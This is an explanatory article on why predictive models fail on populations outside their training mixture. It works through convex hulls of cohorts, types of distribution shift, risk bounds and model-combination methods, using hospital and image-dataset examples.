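# Why models fail on populations outside their training mixture, and how to check before deployment

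## Populations, mixtures and the kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data it is later used on. It can make a model that looked excellent in testing fail, because some of the patterns the model learned hold only in the training data. Medicine has many of the best-documented cases. Hospitals treat different patients, measure them with different machines and record the results in different ways, and a model trained on data from a few hospitals is often used at one that contributed no data.

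*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) shows the usual pattern. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues pooled the records of two Dutch teaching hospitals, OLVG in Amsterdam and Maasstad in Rotterdam, and trained a model to predict which patients would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient who had the outcome higher than a random patient who did not (50% is chance). The pooled model scored 74.0% at OLVG and 70.9% at Maasstad, the same as the model each hospital had trained on its own patients. At a third hospital, Amsterdam UMC, it scored 71.1%.

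Amsterdam UMC's own model, trained on local data, scored 76.5% on the same patients, more than five points higher than the pooled model. This shortfall is not visible from the pooled model's score alone.

### Populations, cohorts and risk

A population is a source of cases, such as the patients of one hospital. Each case has an input X (lab results, vital signs, an image) and a label Y (a diagnosis or an outcome). The population's joint distribution, P(X, Y), gives the frequency of every combination of input and label. It therefore determines how often each input occurs, how common the disease is, and how likely the disease is given particular findings. A cohort is a set of cases sampled from one population and still identifiable as a group in the data.

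In machine learning papers, "domain" usually means the joint distribution of one population. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) list some reasons why two medical domains differ, including how staff collect specimens, which batch of chemicals they use, and the patients' diets and genes. They also describe what they call the Harvard-Stanford problem, in which a predictor trained at either institution can make more errors at the other than the predictor trained there. Comparing an outside predictor with a local one in this way exposed the shortfall at Amsterdam UMC.

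The risk of a model f on population d, written R_d(f), is its expected loss there. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. Risk always belongs to a model and a population together, so a phrase like "the accuracy of the model" is incomplete until someone names the population. (AUROC compares pairs of patients, so it is not a risk in this strict sense, and the arithmetic of risks carries over to it only roughly.)

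Pooled training, or empirical risk minimisation, puts all the cohorts into one dataset and picks the model with the lowest average loss over it. Nothing in the procedure depends on which cohort a case came from.

### What a random split measures

Developers commonly check a model by holding out a random part of the data, training on the rest and measuring the loss on the held-out part. Because the split is random, both parts are samples from the same distribution, and the test result estimates the risk on that distribution only. Repeating the split many times gives a steadier estimate of that risk. The guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) therefore recommends first deciding what will be new at deployment (a record, a patient, a device or a whole center) and then choosing the split.

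In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect self-harm in emergency triage notes from a large Melbourne hospital, and held back a fifth of the notes from the same years for testing. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds rare cases without many false alarms. It was 0.84 on both the held-back notes and the same hospital's notes from the next four years, so the original test gave a good estimate for that hospital. At a regional hospital 150 km away, it was 0.78. Self-harm cases there more often involved swallowing medication, and the nurses wrote about them differently.

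*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of models for intensive care, found that AUROC was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on outside cohorts than on internal ones in the studies that reported both. Only a third of the reviewed studies had tested on outside data.

Much worse can happen when cohort and label coincide. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a case that some of its contributors advised on. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used university students as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption. Accuracy on a random held-out split would also have been nearly perfect, but the test would have been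 useless in a clinic.

### Mixtures and the convex hull

Suppose the training data come from D cohorts, and cohort d supplies a share a_d of the cases. The training mixture is then

P_S = a_1 P_1 + a_2 P_2 + ... + a_D P_D,

where S stands for the set of training cohorts, no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. To draw a case from P_S, pick a cohort with probability equal to its weight and then pick a case from that cohort. The model's risk on the mixture is the same weighted average of its risks on the cohorts:

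R_S(f) = a_1 R_1(f) + a_2 R_2(f) + ... + a_D R_D(f).

Pooled training is meant to minimise this quantity. The weights usually depend on how many patients each source happens to have on file. OLVG had 19,417 and Maasstad 10,092, so the Dutch pool had weights of about 0.66 and 0.34.

If the two cohorts stay fixed and only their weights vary, the possible mixtures are a P_1 + (1 − a) P_2, with a between 0 and 1 inclusive. These mixtures form a line segment with one cohort at each end, called the convex hull of the two cohorts. Each point on the segment is a whole distribution of patients. At the midpoint, half the patients come from one hospital and half from the other, and none are halfway between the two.

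The Dutch figures show how a hospital can seem to lie on the segment and still not be on it. Cardiac surgery patients made up about 60% of the OLVG cases, and Maasstad performs no cardiac surgery, so their share runs from 0 to about 60% along the segment. At Amsterdam UMC the share was about 47%, and a blend of four parts OLVG to one part Maasstad would have about the same share.

But no mixture of OLVG and Maasstad matches Amsterdam UMC's outcomes. Among cardiac surgery patients, 4.3% at OLVG died or returned to intensive care within the week, against 2.2% at Amsterdam UMC. Maasstad has no cardiac surgery patients, so any mixture that includes them has OLVG's rate of 4.3% for that group, whatever the weights. The pooled model predicted an average risk of 6.8% for Amsterdam UMC's cardiac surgery patients, about three times the true rate.

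With three cohorts, the hull is a triangle. Each corner is a cohort, each edge holds the mixtures of two cohorts, and the interior holds the mixtures of all three. If Amsterdam UMC joined the Dutch pool as a third cohort, a fourth hospital with a cardiac outcome rate of 3% might fall inside the triangle, although a match on that one rate would be far from proof. If the third cohort were already a mixture of the first two, the hull would still be the segment between them. The same definition applies to more cohorts, though the shape becomes hard to draw.

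Two joint distributions over dozens of clinical measurements can differ in many ways, and a handful of cohorts spans very few of them. So almost no real hospital's population will lie exactly in the hull of a few others. Any useful claim about the hull has to be about populations near it, which requires a measure of distance.

### Three kinds of shift

The hull describes where a target population lies relative to the cohorts. An older vocabulary describes which part of the joint distribution has changed.

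Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. The standard example is a model trained on younger patients and used on older ones. Patient ages do vary between real sites. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a mammography model from Duke University on images from Emory University and from the software vendor iCAD. Patients aged 50 or under accounted for 17% of the Duke test images, 30% of Emory's and about 10% of iCAD's. This difference is a covariate shift if a mass of a given appearance in a patient of a given age is equally likely to be malignant at every site.

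Under label shift the prevalence P(Y) changes, while P(X|Y), the way each condition presents, stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model trained when a disease was rare and deployed during an outbreak. Sick patients look as they did before, but there are more of them.

A change in prevalence also changes P(Y|X), even if the disease presents exactly as before. Take a finding that occurs in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A patient with the finding has about a 16% chance of being sick when prevalence is 2%, and a 69% chance when it is 20%. A model fitted at the lower prevalence will therefore underestimate the risk at the higher one. The correction is simple in principle, since it requires only the new prevalence. A change in prevalence partly explains why models for appendicitis in children did worse at a second hospital in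 *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) that a change in prevalence doesn't explain. The same findings now call for a different label. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the redefinition of sepsis as an example. The older Sepsis-2 criteria relied on signs of inflammation, while the newer Sepsis-3 criteria rely on signs of organ dysfunction, so a patient with an unchanged chart can have sepsis under one definition and not the other. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe form of shift. One reason to agree is that concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, and then it can't be detected from unlabelled patient data.

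Real shifts are seldom of only one kind. Butler and colleagues consider combinations more common than not in healthcare, and they illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A sepsis model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have visibly different distributions. The team assumes covariate shift and gives more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones, but this helps little. The hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient, so the team needs to calibrate the measurements. Equipment differences may also contribute to the shift in the mammography data, because all of the Emory images came from Hologic machines and four-fifths of the Duke images came from GE machines.

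A target with any of the three labels may lie inside or outside the hull. For example, a new prevalence may fall between those of the training cohorts or far beyond them.

### Changed proportions and new groups

A target population can contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions, or it can contain a group that the training data lack. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, formalizes this distinction by treating both training and test data as weighted mixtures of domains. It defines subpopulation shift as the case where every test domain also occurs in training and only the weights differ, and domain generalization as the case where the test domains are absent from training. It also allows for hybrids, since a group may be present in training but so rare that it is nearly absent.

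The Dutch hospitals show both situations, depending on where the model was trained. When a model trained at OLVG is used at Maasstad, the proportions change, because the cardiac surgery patients disappear and the remaining kinds of patient are familiar. That model scored 70.5% at Maasstad, against 70.9% for the local model. When a model trained at Maasstad is used at OLVG, cardiac surgery patients are a new group. That model scored five points below the local one, and the loss was concentrated in the new group. The gap was 7.5 points on cardiac surgery patients and about one point on everyone else, which is within the variation between test runs.

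Whether a change counts as one of proportions depends partly on how the developers divide their data. A clinic that admitted only cardiac surgery patients like OLVG's would lie outside the segment between OLVG and Maasstad, where the share of such patients never exceeds 60%. If the developers split OLVG's records into a cardiac cohort and a general one, the same clinic would lie at a corner of the new hull, even though the data hadn't changed. A hull therefore means little until someone has specified the cohorts that define it.

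### The claim about the hull

Some assumption about the target population is unavoidable. Dive into Deep Learning notes that if the inputs stayed the same while every label flipped, the training data would not reveal the change. Dwork and colleagues similarly point out that observing many populations provides no information about a very different one if the observed populations are all identical.

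A common assumption is that low risk on the training mixture does not guarantee low risk on a target population unless the target lies near the convex hull of the training cohorts. *Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers* (Rasmussen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Parkinson's disease detection across five cohorts of brain recordings, states it in this form. The claim is based on mathematical bounds, such as those in the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021), that add a penalty for the target's distance from the cohorts.

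The claim is about guarantees, and a model can do well on a target far from the hull without one, for instance because it relies on a sign of disease that is the same everywhere. Strictly read, the claim also does not guarantee that a target near the hull is safe. Pooled training minimises risk at a single point of the hull, the mixture with the weights that the data happened to have. The hull also contains every other weighting, including each cohort on its own, and some of those points may be far from the training mixture.

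Someone building such a model, or deciding whether to use one, can test the claim in the order the work requires. They first establish what low risk on the mixture guarantees inside the hull, and what can still be said outside it. They then locate the target population and distinguish a change in its inputs from a change in how those inputs relate to the label. This lets them look for the features that will not hold, and test the model on whole cohorts it has never seen. The results help them choose a training objective, decide which data to add, and decide whether to deploy the model, adapt it or decline to use it.

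## Work out what the training mixture guarantees inside its hull

Suppose a target population Q is exactly a mixture of the D training cohorts, with weights q_1 to q_D that may differ from the training weights a_1 to a_D. A fixed model's risk on Q is then the average of its risks on the cohorts, weighted by q_1 to q_D.

### Risk on a mixture

To compute the risk of a model f on Q, take every combination of input x and label y, multiply the loss by the frequency of that combination in Q, and add up the results:

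R_Q(f) = sum over all (x, y) of Q(x, y) × loss(f, x, y).

Because Q is a mixture, Q(x, y) equals q_1 P_1(x, y) + ... + q_D P_D(x, y). Substituting this splits the sum into one part per cohort, and each part is the cohort's risk times its weight:

R_Q(f) = q_1 R_1(f) + q_2 R_2(f) + ... + q_D R_D(f).

The earlier equation for the training mixture is the special case where the weights q equal the weights a.

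Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, trained one network on three collections of digit images: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), MNIST and USPS (both handwritten). Its accuracy was 90.9% on SVHN, 99.1% on MNIST and 96.0% on USPS. The three test sets contain 26,032, 10,000 and 2,007 images, so the equation gives 93.3% for all of them together, which matches the figure in the paper.

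The model's risk on any population in the hull is a weighted average of its risks on the training cohorts, so it can't exceed the worst-cohort risk. If the error rate is at most 8% on each training cohort, it is at most 8% on any mixture of them, whatever the weights. No smaller upper bound holds for the whole hull, because the hull includes the worst cohort itself.

This bound holds however the developers trained the model, but it applies to true risks, and developers only have estimates. Two errors in 50 test cases give an estimate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%. So a small cohort can make the bound much less certain than it appears from a pooled test result.

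The bound also fails for AUROC, which many of the hospital studies use. Suppose a model gives every sick patient a score of 0.9 and every healthy one 0.8 at one hospital, and 0.3 and 0.2 at another with the same prevalence. AUROC is 100% at both. In an even mixture, a quarter of the sick-healthy pairs contain a sick patient from the second hospital (0.3) and a healthy one from the first (0.8). The model ranks those pairs wrongly, so AUROC on the mixture is 75%. A team that reports AUROC for each cohort should also report a per-case loss.

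A high worst-cohort risk, for its part, doesn't always mean a bad model. As Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, point out, the cohort with the noisiest outcomes can dominate the figure, since even the best possible model would have a high risk there. One alternative is regret, which is the model's risk on a population minus the lowest risk that any model of the same class could reach on it. (Comparing the pooled Dutch model with Amsterdam UMC's own was a rough version of this.)

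Regret is not linear in the weights, because the best model changes from one mixture to the next. But Freni and colleagues prove, for squared error, that the highest regret in the hull also occurs at one of the cohorts. This is because a single model can do no better on a mixture than the cohorts' own best models do on their own patients, so the lowest achievable risk on a mixture is at least the weighted average of the lowest achievable risks on the cohorts. The regret on the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the cohorts' regrets.

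### What a low pooled risk leaves open

If two patient populations supply 90% and 10% of the training data, and a model has error rates of 0% and 50% on them, its pooled error rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%. A target site that draws 30% of its patients from the first population and 70% from the second is inside the hull, but the model's error rate there is 0.3 × 0% + 0.7 × 50% = 35%. At a site that resembles only the second population, the error rate is 50%, the same as tossing a coin to answer a yes-or-no question.

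A model with a 5% error rate on both cohorts would have the same pooled figure, and its error rate would be 5% everywhere in the hull. You cannot tell these two models apart from the pooled figure alone.

It does give a weaker bound. Since no cohort's risk is negative, a_d R_d(f) can't exceed the whole sum R_S(f), and dividing by the weight gives

R_d(f) ≤ R_S(f) / a_d.

For the cohort with 10% of the data, the bound is 5% / 0.1 = 50%, which is exactly its error rate in the example. In the Dutch pool, Maasstad supplied about 34% of the cases, so a model's risk there could be up to 2.9 times its pooled risk. If a hospital supplied 1% of the cases, a model with a pooled error rate of 5% could have any error rate in that hospital.

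For a mixture, the multiplier is the largest ratio q_d / a_d. In the example, the second cohort's share rises from 10% to 70%, a ratio of 7, and 7 × 5% is again 35%. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) proves a more general result for populations that share one labelling rule. It implies that a model's risk on the target is at most its risk in training times the largest density ratio, which is the greatest factor by which any input is more common in the target than in training.

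The imbalance between 90% and 10% is only part of the problem. Even when D cohorts have equal weights, one cohort's risk can be D times the pooled risk, and pooled training may well produce a model that neglects a cohort. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements by the few directions along which they vary most. The example has two equally weighted populations and three uncorrelated measurements, which account for 90%, 10% and 0% of the variance in the first population and 0%, 40% and 60% in the second.

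The best single direction for the pooled data is the first measurement. It explains 90% of the variance in one population and none in the other, for an average of 45%. A direction that combines the first and third measurements explains 36% in both. Fries and colleagues found this direction by optimising the worst case instead of the average. Predictive models can also be trained this way (see "Choose a training objective").

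### The labels have to mix too

The derivation replaced Q(x, y), the joint frequency of inputs and labels, with a mixture, so checking only the inputs can wrongly suggest that the condition is met. For example, Amsterdam UMC's share of cardiac surgery patients matched a blend of the two training hospitals, but its outcomes among those patients did not.

The risk can then exceed the worst-cohort risk by a wide margin. Suppose there are two types of patient, A and B, equally common everywhere. At hospital 1, all type A patients are sick and all type B patients are healthy; at hospital 2, the reverse is true. A model that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of 50% at each hospital, and hence on every mixture of the two. At a third hospital, both types are sick, so the model is wrong about every patient. Yet the inputs there are identical to those in training, and for each type of patient,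 the relation between input and label occurs in the training data. The third hospital is not a mixture of the first two because a mixture has to apply the same weights to both types, whereas this hospital's type A patients match those at hospital 1 and its type B patients match those at hospital 2.

Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) is the same in all the cohorts and in the target, so it is enough to check that the target's input distribution lies in the hull of the cohorts' input distributions. Multiplying a mixture of input distributions by the shared P(Y|X) gives a mixture of the joint distributions with the same weights. Under label shift, where each condition presents the same way everywhere, a target with a prevalence of 10% lies in the hull of two cohorts with prevalences of 5% and 20%, because mixing two parts of the first with one part of the second gives 10%.

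A weaker condition than a joint mixture is sometimes enough. Freni and colleagues consider predicting a number, such as a lab value, when the inputs have the same distribution everywhere. Suppose the average outcome for each input in the target is a weighted average of the cohorts' average outcomes, with the same weights for every input. The worst-cohort bound on squared error then extends to the target if outcomes are equally noisy at all sites. If the noise differs, the bound can fail, because a target with noisier outcomes than any cohort will have a higher squared error even if its averages fit perfectly. The bound on regret doesn't require equal noise, but the model class must include the weighted averages of the cohorts' best predictions.

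### Combining one model per cohort

So far we have considered one model, whose worst-cohort risk might be poor. Suppose instead that each cohort has its own model h_d, with risk at most ε on that cohort. This is realistic for hospitals, since privacy rules may prevent them from pooling records but allow them to share a trained model. The aim is to combine the models into one with risk at most ε on every population in the hull.

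*Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh) shows that the obvious method, averaging the predictions with fixed weights, can fail badly. Its example has only two possible inputs, a and b. The first cohort contains only a, whose label is 1, and its model always predicts 1. The second contains only b, whose label is 0, and its model always predicts 0. Both models are perfect on their own cohorts.

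If the first model has weight z and the second has weight 1 − z, the combined model predicts z for every input. With absolute error as the loss, its risk is 1 − z on a and z on b. Its risk on the even mixture is the average of the two, which is 1/2 for any z. The combined model therefore does no better than always guessing 1/2, even though each original model is perfect on its own population.

The remedy is to let the weights depend on the input. The distribution-weighted combination is

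h_z(x) = sum over d of [z_d P_d(x) / (z_1 P_1(x) + ... + z_D P_D(x))] × h_d(x),

where P_d(x) is the frequency of input x in cohort d, and the weights z_d are non-negative and sum to one. The fraction in brackets is the probability that a patient with input x came from cohort d, if cohort d supplies a share z_d of all patients. When z_1 and z_2 are equal and a patient's findings are three times as common at hospital 1 as at hospital 2, hospital 1's model gets three-quarters of the weight. In the two-point example, input a never occurs in the second cohort, so the first model gets all the weight on a and the second gets all of it on b. The risk is zero on every mixture.

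If the target's weights q are known, setting z = q is enough. Absolute and squared error are convex losses, which means that the loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the separate losses. At input x, the weight of model h_d is q_d P_d(x) / Q(x). Multiplying by Q(x), the frequency of x in the target, cancels the denominator, and summing over the inputs gives

R_Q(h_q) ≤ q_1 R_1(h_1) + ... + q_D R_D(h_D) ≤ ε.

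The weights q are usually unknown. Mansour and colleagues show that defaulting to equal weights can multiply the risk by about D. In one case with two cohorts and ε = 5%, the risk reaches 9.75%.

They also prove that some better choice of z works for all mixtures at once. A fixed-point theorem gives a z for which the combined model has nearly the same risk, γ, on every cohort. By linearity, its risk is then about γ on every mixture, including the one with weights z. For that particular mixture, the rule has exactly the right weights, so its risk there is at most ε. Hence γ is at most about ε, and the same is true of the risk everywhere in the hull. (The "about" can be as small as one likes.)

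This proof doesn't show how to find z, but Hoffman and colleagues supplied an algorithm that searches for the z that makes the risks on the cohorts equal. In the digit experiment, it needed 200 labelled images from each collection. The combined model reached an accuracy of 94.7%, averaged over the three collections and their combinations, against 84.0% for a plain average of the three networks. The network trained on the pooled data reached 94.6%. Pooling therefore worked well here, and the pooled network's worst-cohort accuracy of 90.9% would have shown that. The advantage of the weighted rule is that it reaches about the same accuracy without anyone sharing the full training sets.

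### What the weighted rule requires

The rule requires no information about the target except that it lies in the hull. But it also requires the frequency of each input in each cohort, which is hard to estimate when there are dozens of clinical measurements. *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) replaces the frequencies with a classifier that predicts which cohort an input came from. By Bayes' rule, these predictions contain the same information about the relative weights. Training the classifier requires only unlabelled data.

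The harder requirement is that the cohorts share one relation between input and label. Mansour and colleagues assumed a single correct label for each input. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2017) extended the result to a shared probability P(Y|X). Hospitals 1 and 2 above show why an assumption like this is necessary. Each could have a perfect model, but their inputs are identical, so the weighted rule reduces to a fixed average of the two models. No model that sees only the patient's type can have an error rate below 50% at both hospitals.

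The 2018 paper by Hoffman and colleagues contains a guarantee for models that output probabilities, and it allows the relation to differ between cohorts. This guarantee is less useful than it sounds because the combined scores need not sum to one over the possible labels. For the two hospitals, the rule would give nearly the full score to both "sick" and "healthy" for every patient. The corresponding guarantee for scores that do sum to one again assumes that the relation is the same across cohorts.

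Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) applied the same idea to language models in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*. They trained separate models on Wikipedia, computer code and educational web pages, then trained a small network that sets how much weight each model gets for each text. The combination had an average loss of 4.734 per token (a word or part of a word), against 4.829 for a single model of the same total size trained on all three sources. This is an improvement of about 2%, though they note that an improvement isn't guaranteed in general.

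If an input occurs in none of the cohorts, every P_d(x) is zero and the formula is undefined. Mansour and colleagues add a small constant to each frequency, so the rule falls back on a plain average of the models, the kind that failed in the two-point example. No population inside the hull contains such an input.

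## Work out what can be said outside the hull

A model's risks on the training cohorts determine its risk on the target only when the target is inside the hull. Outside the hull, the same training data can be consistent with different risks on the target, so any guarantee requires an assumption about how the target differs from the cohorts.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose no training cohort contains a patient over 80. Past that age, the risk of dying after an operation might keep rising, or it might level off. The records of patients under 80 would look the same in both cases, so training would produce the same model, which could be right about 85-year-olds in only one of them. Adding more patients under 80 would not help, even if they came from new hospitals.

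*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with pairs of curves. One pair is sin(x) and a degree-9 polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π, the two differ by less than 0.01. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

They proved a limit on how well any method can tell from noisy data which of two such curves produced it. Let e be the root-mean-square difference between the curves on the training range, n the number of measurements and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For at least one of the two curves, the method picks correctly with probability at most

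Φ(e√n / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the sine and the polynomial, e is about 0.0015. With 100 measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin, and raising it to 95% takes about 50,000 measurements. Cross-validation doesn't get around this, since it uses the same data. A few measurements just past the edge of the training range can settle the matter much faster, because the curves separate there.

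Aguilar and colleagues also trained two identical networks on noise-free values of the sine between −π and π, giving one x as input and the other sin x and cos x. On the training range, both had an average error of 0.3%, relative to the average size of the true values. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%. Using sin x and cos x as inputs built in the assumption that the curve repeats, which was correct here. If the polynomial had been the true curve, the second network's error between π and 3π would have been 99.8%.

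Observing more of the possible inputs does not always remove the need for such assumptions. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) considers a learner that sees the correct labels on a growing set of inputs, in any order. If two candidate rules agree on exactly ten inputs, any eleven inputs will include one on which they differ. But with three yes-or-no rules and infinitely many inputs, at least two rules give the same answer at each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. The learner may have seen only those, so no fixed number of observations is always enough to tell the pair apart.

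Unlabelled data from the target doesn't remove the problem either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions make learning possible with labelled cases from one population and unlabelled cases from another. Of the three common assumptions summarised in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), two are necessary for a guarantee: the discrepancy between the two input distributions must be small, and a single model with low error on both populations must exist. The third, covariate shift, can't replace either one. Even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of these cases can be unlabelled ones from the target (Ben-David and Urner, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*).

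### A bound based on distance

A target outside the hull may still be close to it. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to derive a bound on risk.

The bound needs a measure of discrepancy. Take two models from the class under consideration and a threshold t, and count the cases for which the models' predictions differ by more than t. The share of such cases may be 30% in one population and 42% in another, a difference of 0.12. The discrepancy between the populations is the largest such difference over all pairs of models and all thresholds. (Albuquerque and colleagues double this number, which loosens the bound but doesn't alter the argument.)

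Let labels and predictions be numbers from 0 to 1, and let the loss be the absolute difference between them. For simplicity, suppose the cohorts share one labelling rule g, which gives the correct label for each input, while the target Q has its own rule g_Q. The projection of Q is the mixture of cohorts, with weights w_1 to w_D, that has the smallest discrepancy from Q. The derivation goes from the target to the cohorts in three steps.

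1. Replace the target's labels with the cohorts' labels. The loss |f(x) − g_Q(x)| is at most |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g_Q(x)|. The average of the last term over the target's cases is the labelling disagreement.
2. Replace the target's inputs with the projection's inputs. The average of |f(x) − g(x)| equals the share of cases in which it exceeds t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1. Each of these shares changes by at most the discrepancy between Q and its projection, so their average does too. (This step treats g as one of the models in the class.)
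3. Split the projection into its cohorts. By linearity, the risk on the projection is the weighted average of the cohort risks.

Together, these steps give

R_Q(f) ≤ w_1 R_1(f) + ... + w_D R_D(f) + distance + disagreement,

where the distance is the discrepancy between Q and its projection. If the average cohort risk is 6%, the distance is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.03, the risk on the target is at most 19%.

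The published theorem has a fourth term, because Albuquerque and colleagues compare the target with each cohort separately. The discrepancy between the target and a cohort is at most the distance from the target to the projection plus the discrepancy between the projection and that cohort. Any share measured on the projection is a weighted average of the cohorts' shares, so it can't differ from one cohort's share by more than the spread, which is the largest discrepancy between any two cohorts. Adding a spread of 0.20 raises the bound in the example from 19% to 39%.

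Developers can estimate the spread from the training inputs alone, but they need some inputs from the target to estimate the distance. They can also reduce the spread by training on features that make the cohorts hard to tell apart (see "Choose a training objective").

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, split the theorem into two cases. In both, the bound is the sum of the average cohort risk, the labelling disagreement and a third term. The third term is twice the spread for a target inside the hull, and the distance plus the spread for a target outside it. Zhang and colleagues describe their inside bound as tighter than the earlier one, but Albuquerque and colleagues had already proved a bound that counts the spread only once for a target inside the hull with the same labelling rule.

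The two cases also give an odd result when the distance is smaller than the spread, because a target just outside the hull then gets a smaller bound than a target inside it. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this by redefining out-of-distribution data as data farther from every mixture than the spread. Under this definition, though, adding one very unusual cohort increases the spread, so unrelated populations may stop counting as out-of-distribution.

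Inside the hull of joint distributions, the extra terms are unnecessary because the risk is exactly the weighted average of the cohort risks. In the digit experiment from the previous section, photographs of house numbers look nothing like handwriting, so the spread for a flexible class of networks would be close to its maximum of 1. A bound that includes the spread would therefore allow an error rate of 100%, although the actual rate on the three collections together was 6.7%.

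Outside the hull, a large bound doesn't predict failure. Suppose a new hospital prints its name in the corner of every X-ray. If the class includes models that react to the corner, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless, but a model that ignores the corner will do as well as before.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give an artificial example in which three rules face the same distant target. The label depends on ten yes-or-no causes and a hidden factor. Each cause is present in 10% of cases in one training population, 50% in the other and 70% in the target. A marker W records the hidden factor almost perfectly in training but is random in the target. Another marker, Z, is a consequence of the label: it equals the label in 90% of cases and W in the rest, everywhere. The error rates are:

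| Rule based on | Training population 1 | Training population 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The target is equally far from the hull in all three rows, so distance can't explain why only one rule fails. The difference is that the mechanism behind W changed and the mechanism behind Z did not. Jalaldoust and colleagues express such assumptions in a causal diagram, which shows how variables influence one another and where the populations may differ. They use the diagram and the training data to estimate the highest risk a given model could have on the target. This estimate can be far more informative than a distance, but only if the diagram is right.

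### Past the ends of the segment

Sometimes it is reasonable to assume that the target differs from the cohorts in the same way as they differ from each other, but to a greater degree. With two cohorts, such a target lies beyond one end of the segment between them. It is an affine combination of the cohorts in which the weights λ_1 to λ_D still sum to one, but some are negative. The equation for the risk on a mixture also holds with negative weights. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) proposed training models for such populations.

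Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green, shows how much can go wrong on this line. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The shape of the digit gives the right label in 75% of cases in every population. The colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one training cohort, 80% in the other and only 10% in the target. If the 90% cohort has weight λ and the 80% cohort has weight 1 − λ, the target has to satisfy

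0.9λ + 0.8(1 − λ) = 0.1,

which gives λ = −7. The target's weights are therefore −7 and 8. They reproduce the whole joint distribution and not only the colour, because the populations are otherwise identical.

A rule that predicts the label from colour has an error rate of 10% on one cohort and 20% on the other. On the target, its error rate is −7 × 10% + 8 × 20% = 90%. A rule based on shape has an error rate of 25% on both cohorts, so its error rate on the target is −7 × 25% + 8 × 25% = 25%.

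Pooled training favours colour because its average error of 15% is lower than 25%. Minimising the worst-cohort risk also favours colour, because 20% is lower than 25%. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, a network trained on the pooled data was 87.4% accurate in training but 17.1% accurate on the target. Optimising for the worst cohort raised target accuracy only to 22.3%, while a network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%.

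The shape rule succeeds because its risk is the same on both cohorts. If every cohort has risk r, any affine combination of them has risk λ_1 r + ... + λ_D r = r, however far it lies from the hull, because the weights sum to one. The risk must also be low, since even a coin toss has the same error rate, 50%, on every population.

The equality also has to be nearly exact. If the shape rule's measured error rates were 24% and 26% instead of both being 25%, the calculation would give −7 × 24% + 8 × 26% = 40% for the target. If the two figures were swapped, it would give 10%. A standard error of one percentage point on each cohort becomes nearly 11 points on the target, so estimates from small cohorts are very imprecise for a target this far away.

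Developers who don't know the target's weights can limit how negative they may be. Suppose each λ_d is at least −η. Write λ_d as −η + m_d, where no m_d is negative. Since the λ's sum to one, the m's sum to 1 + Dη. The risk is highest when all of this extra weight goes to the cohort with the highest risk, so the worst case is

(1 + Dη) R_max − η(R_1 + ... + R_D) = R_max + Dη(R_max − R_mean),

where R_max is the worst-cohort risk and R_mean is the plain average of the cohort risks. The penalty for extrapolating is therefore proportional to the gap between the worst cohort and the average.

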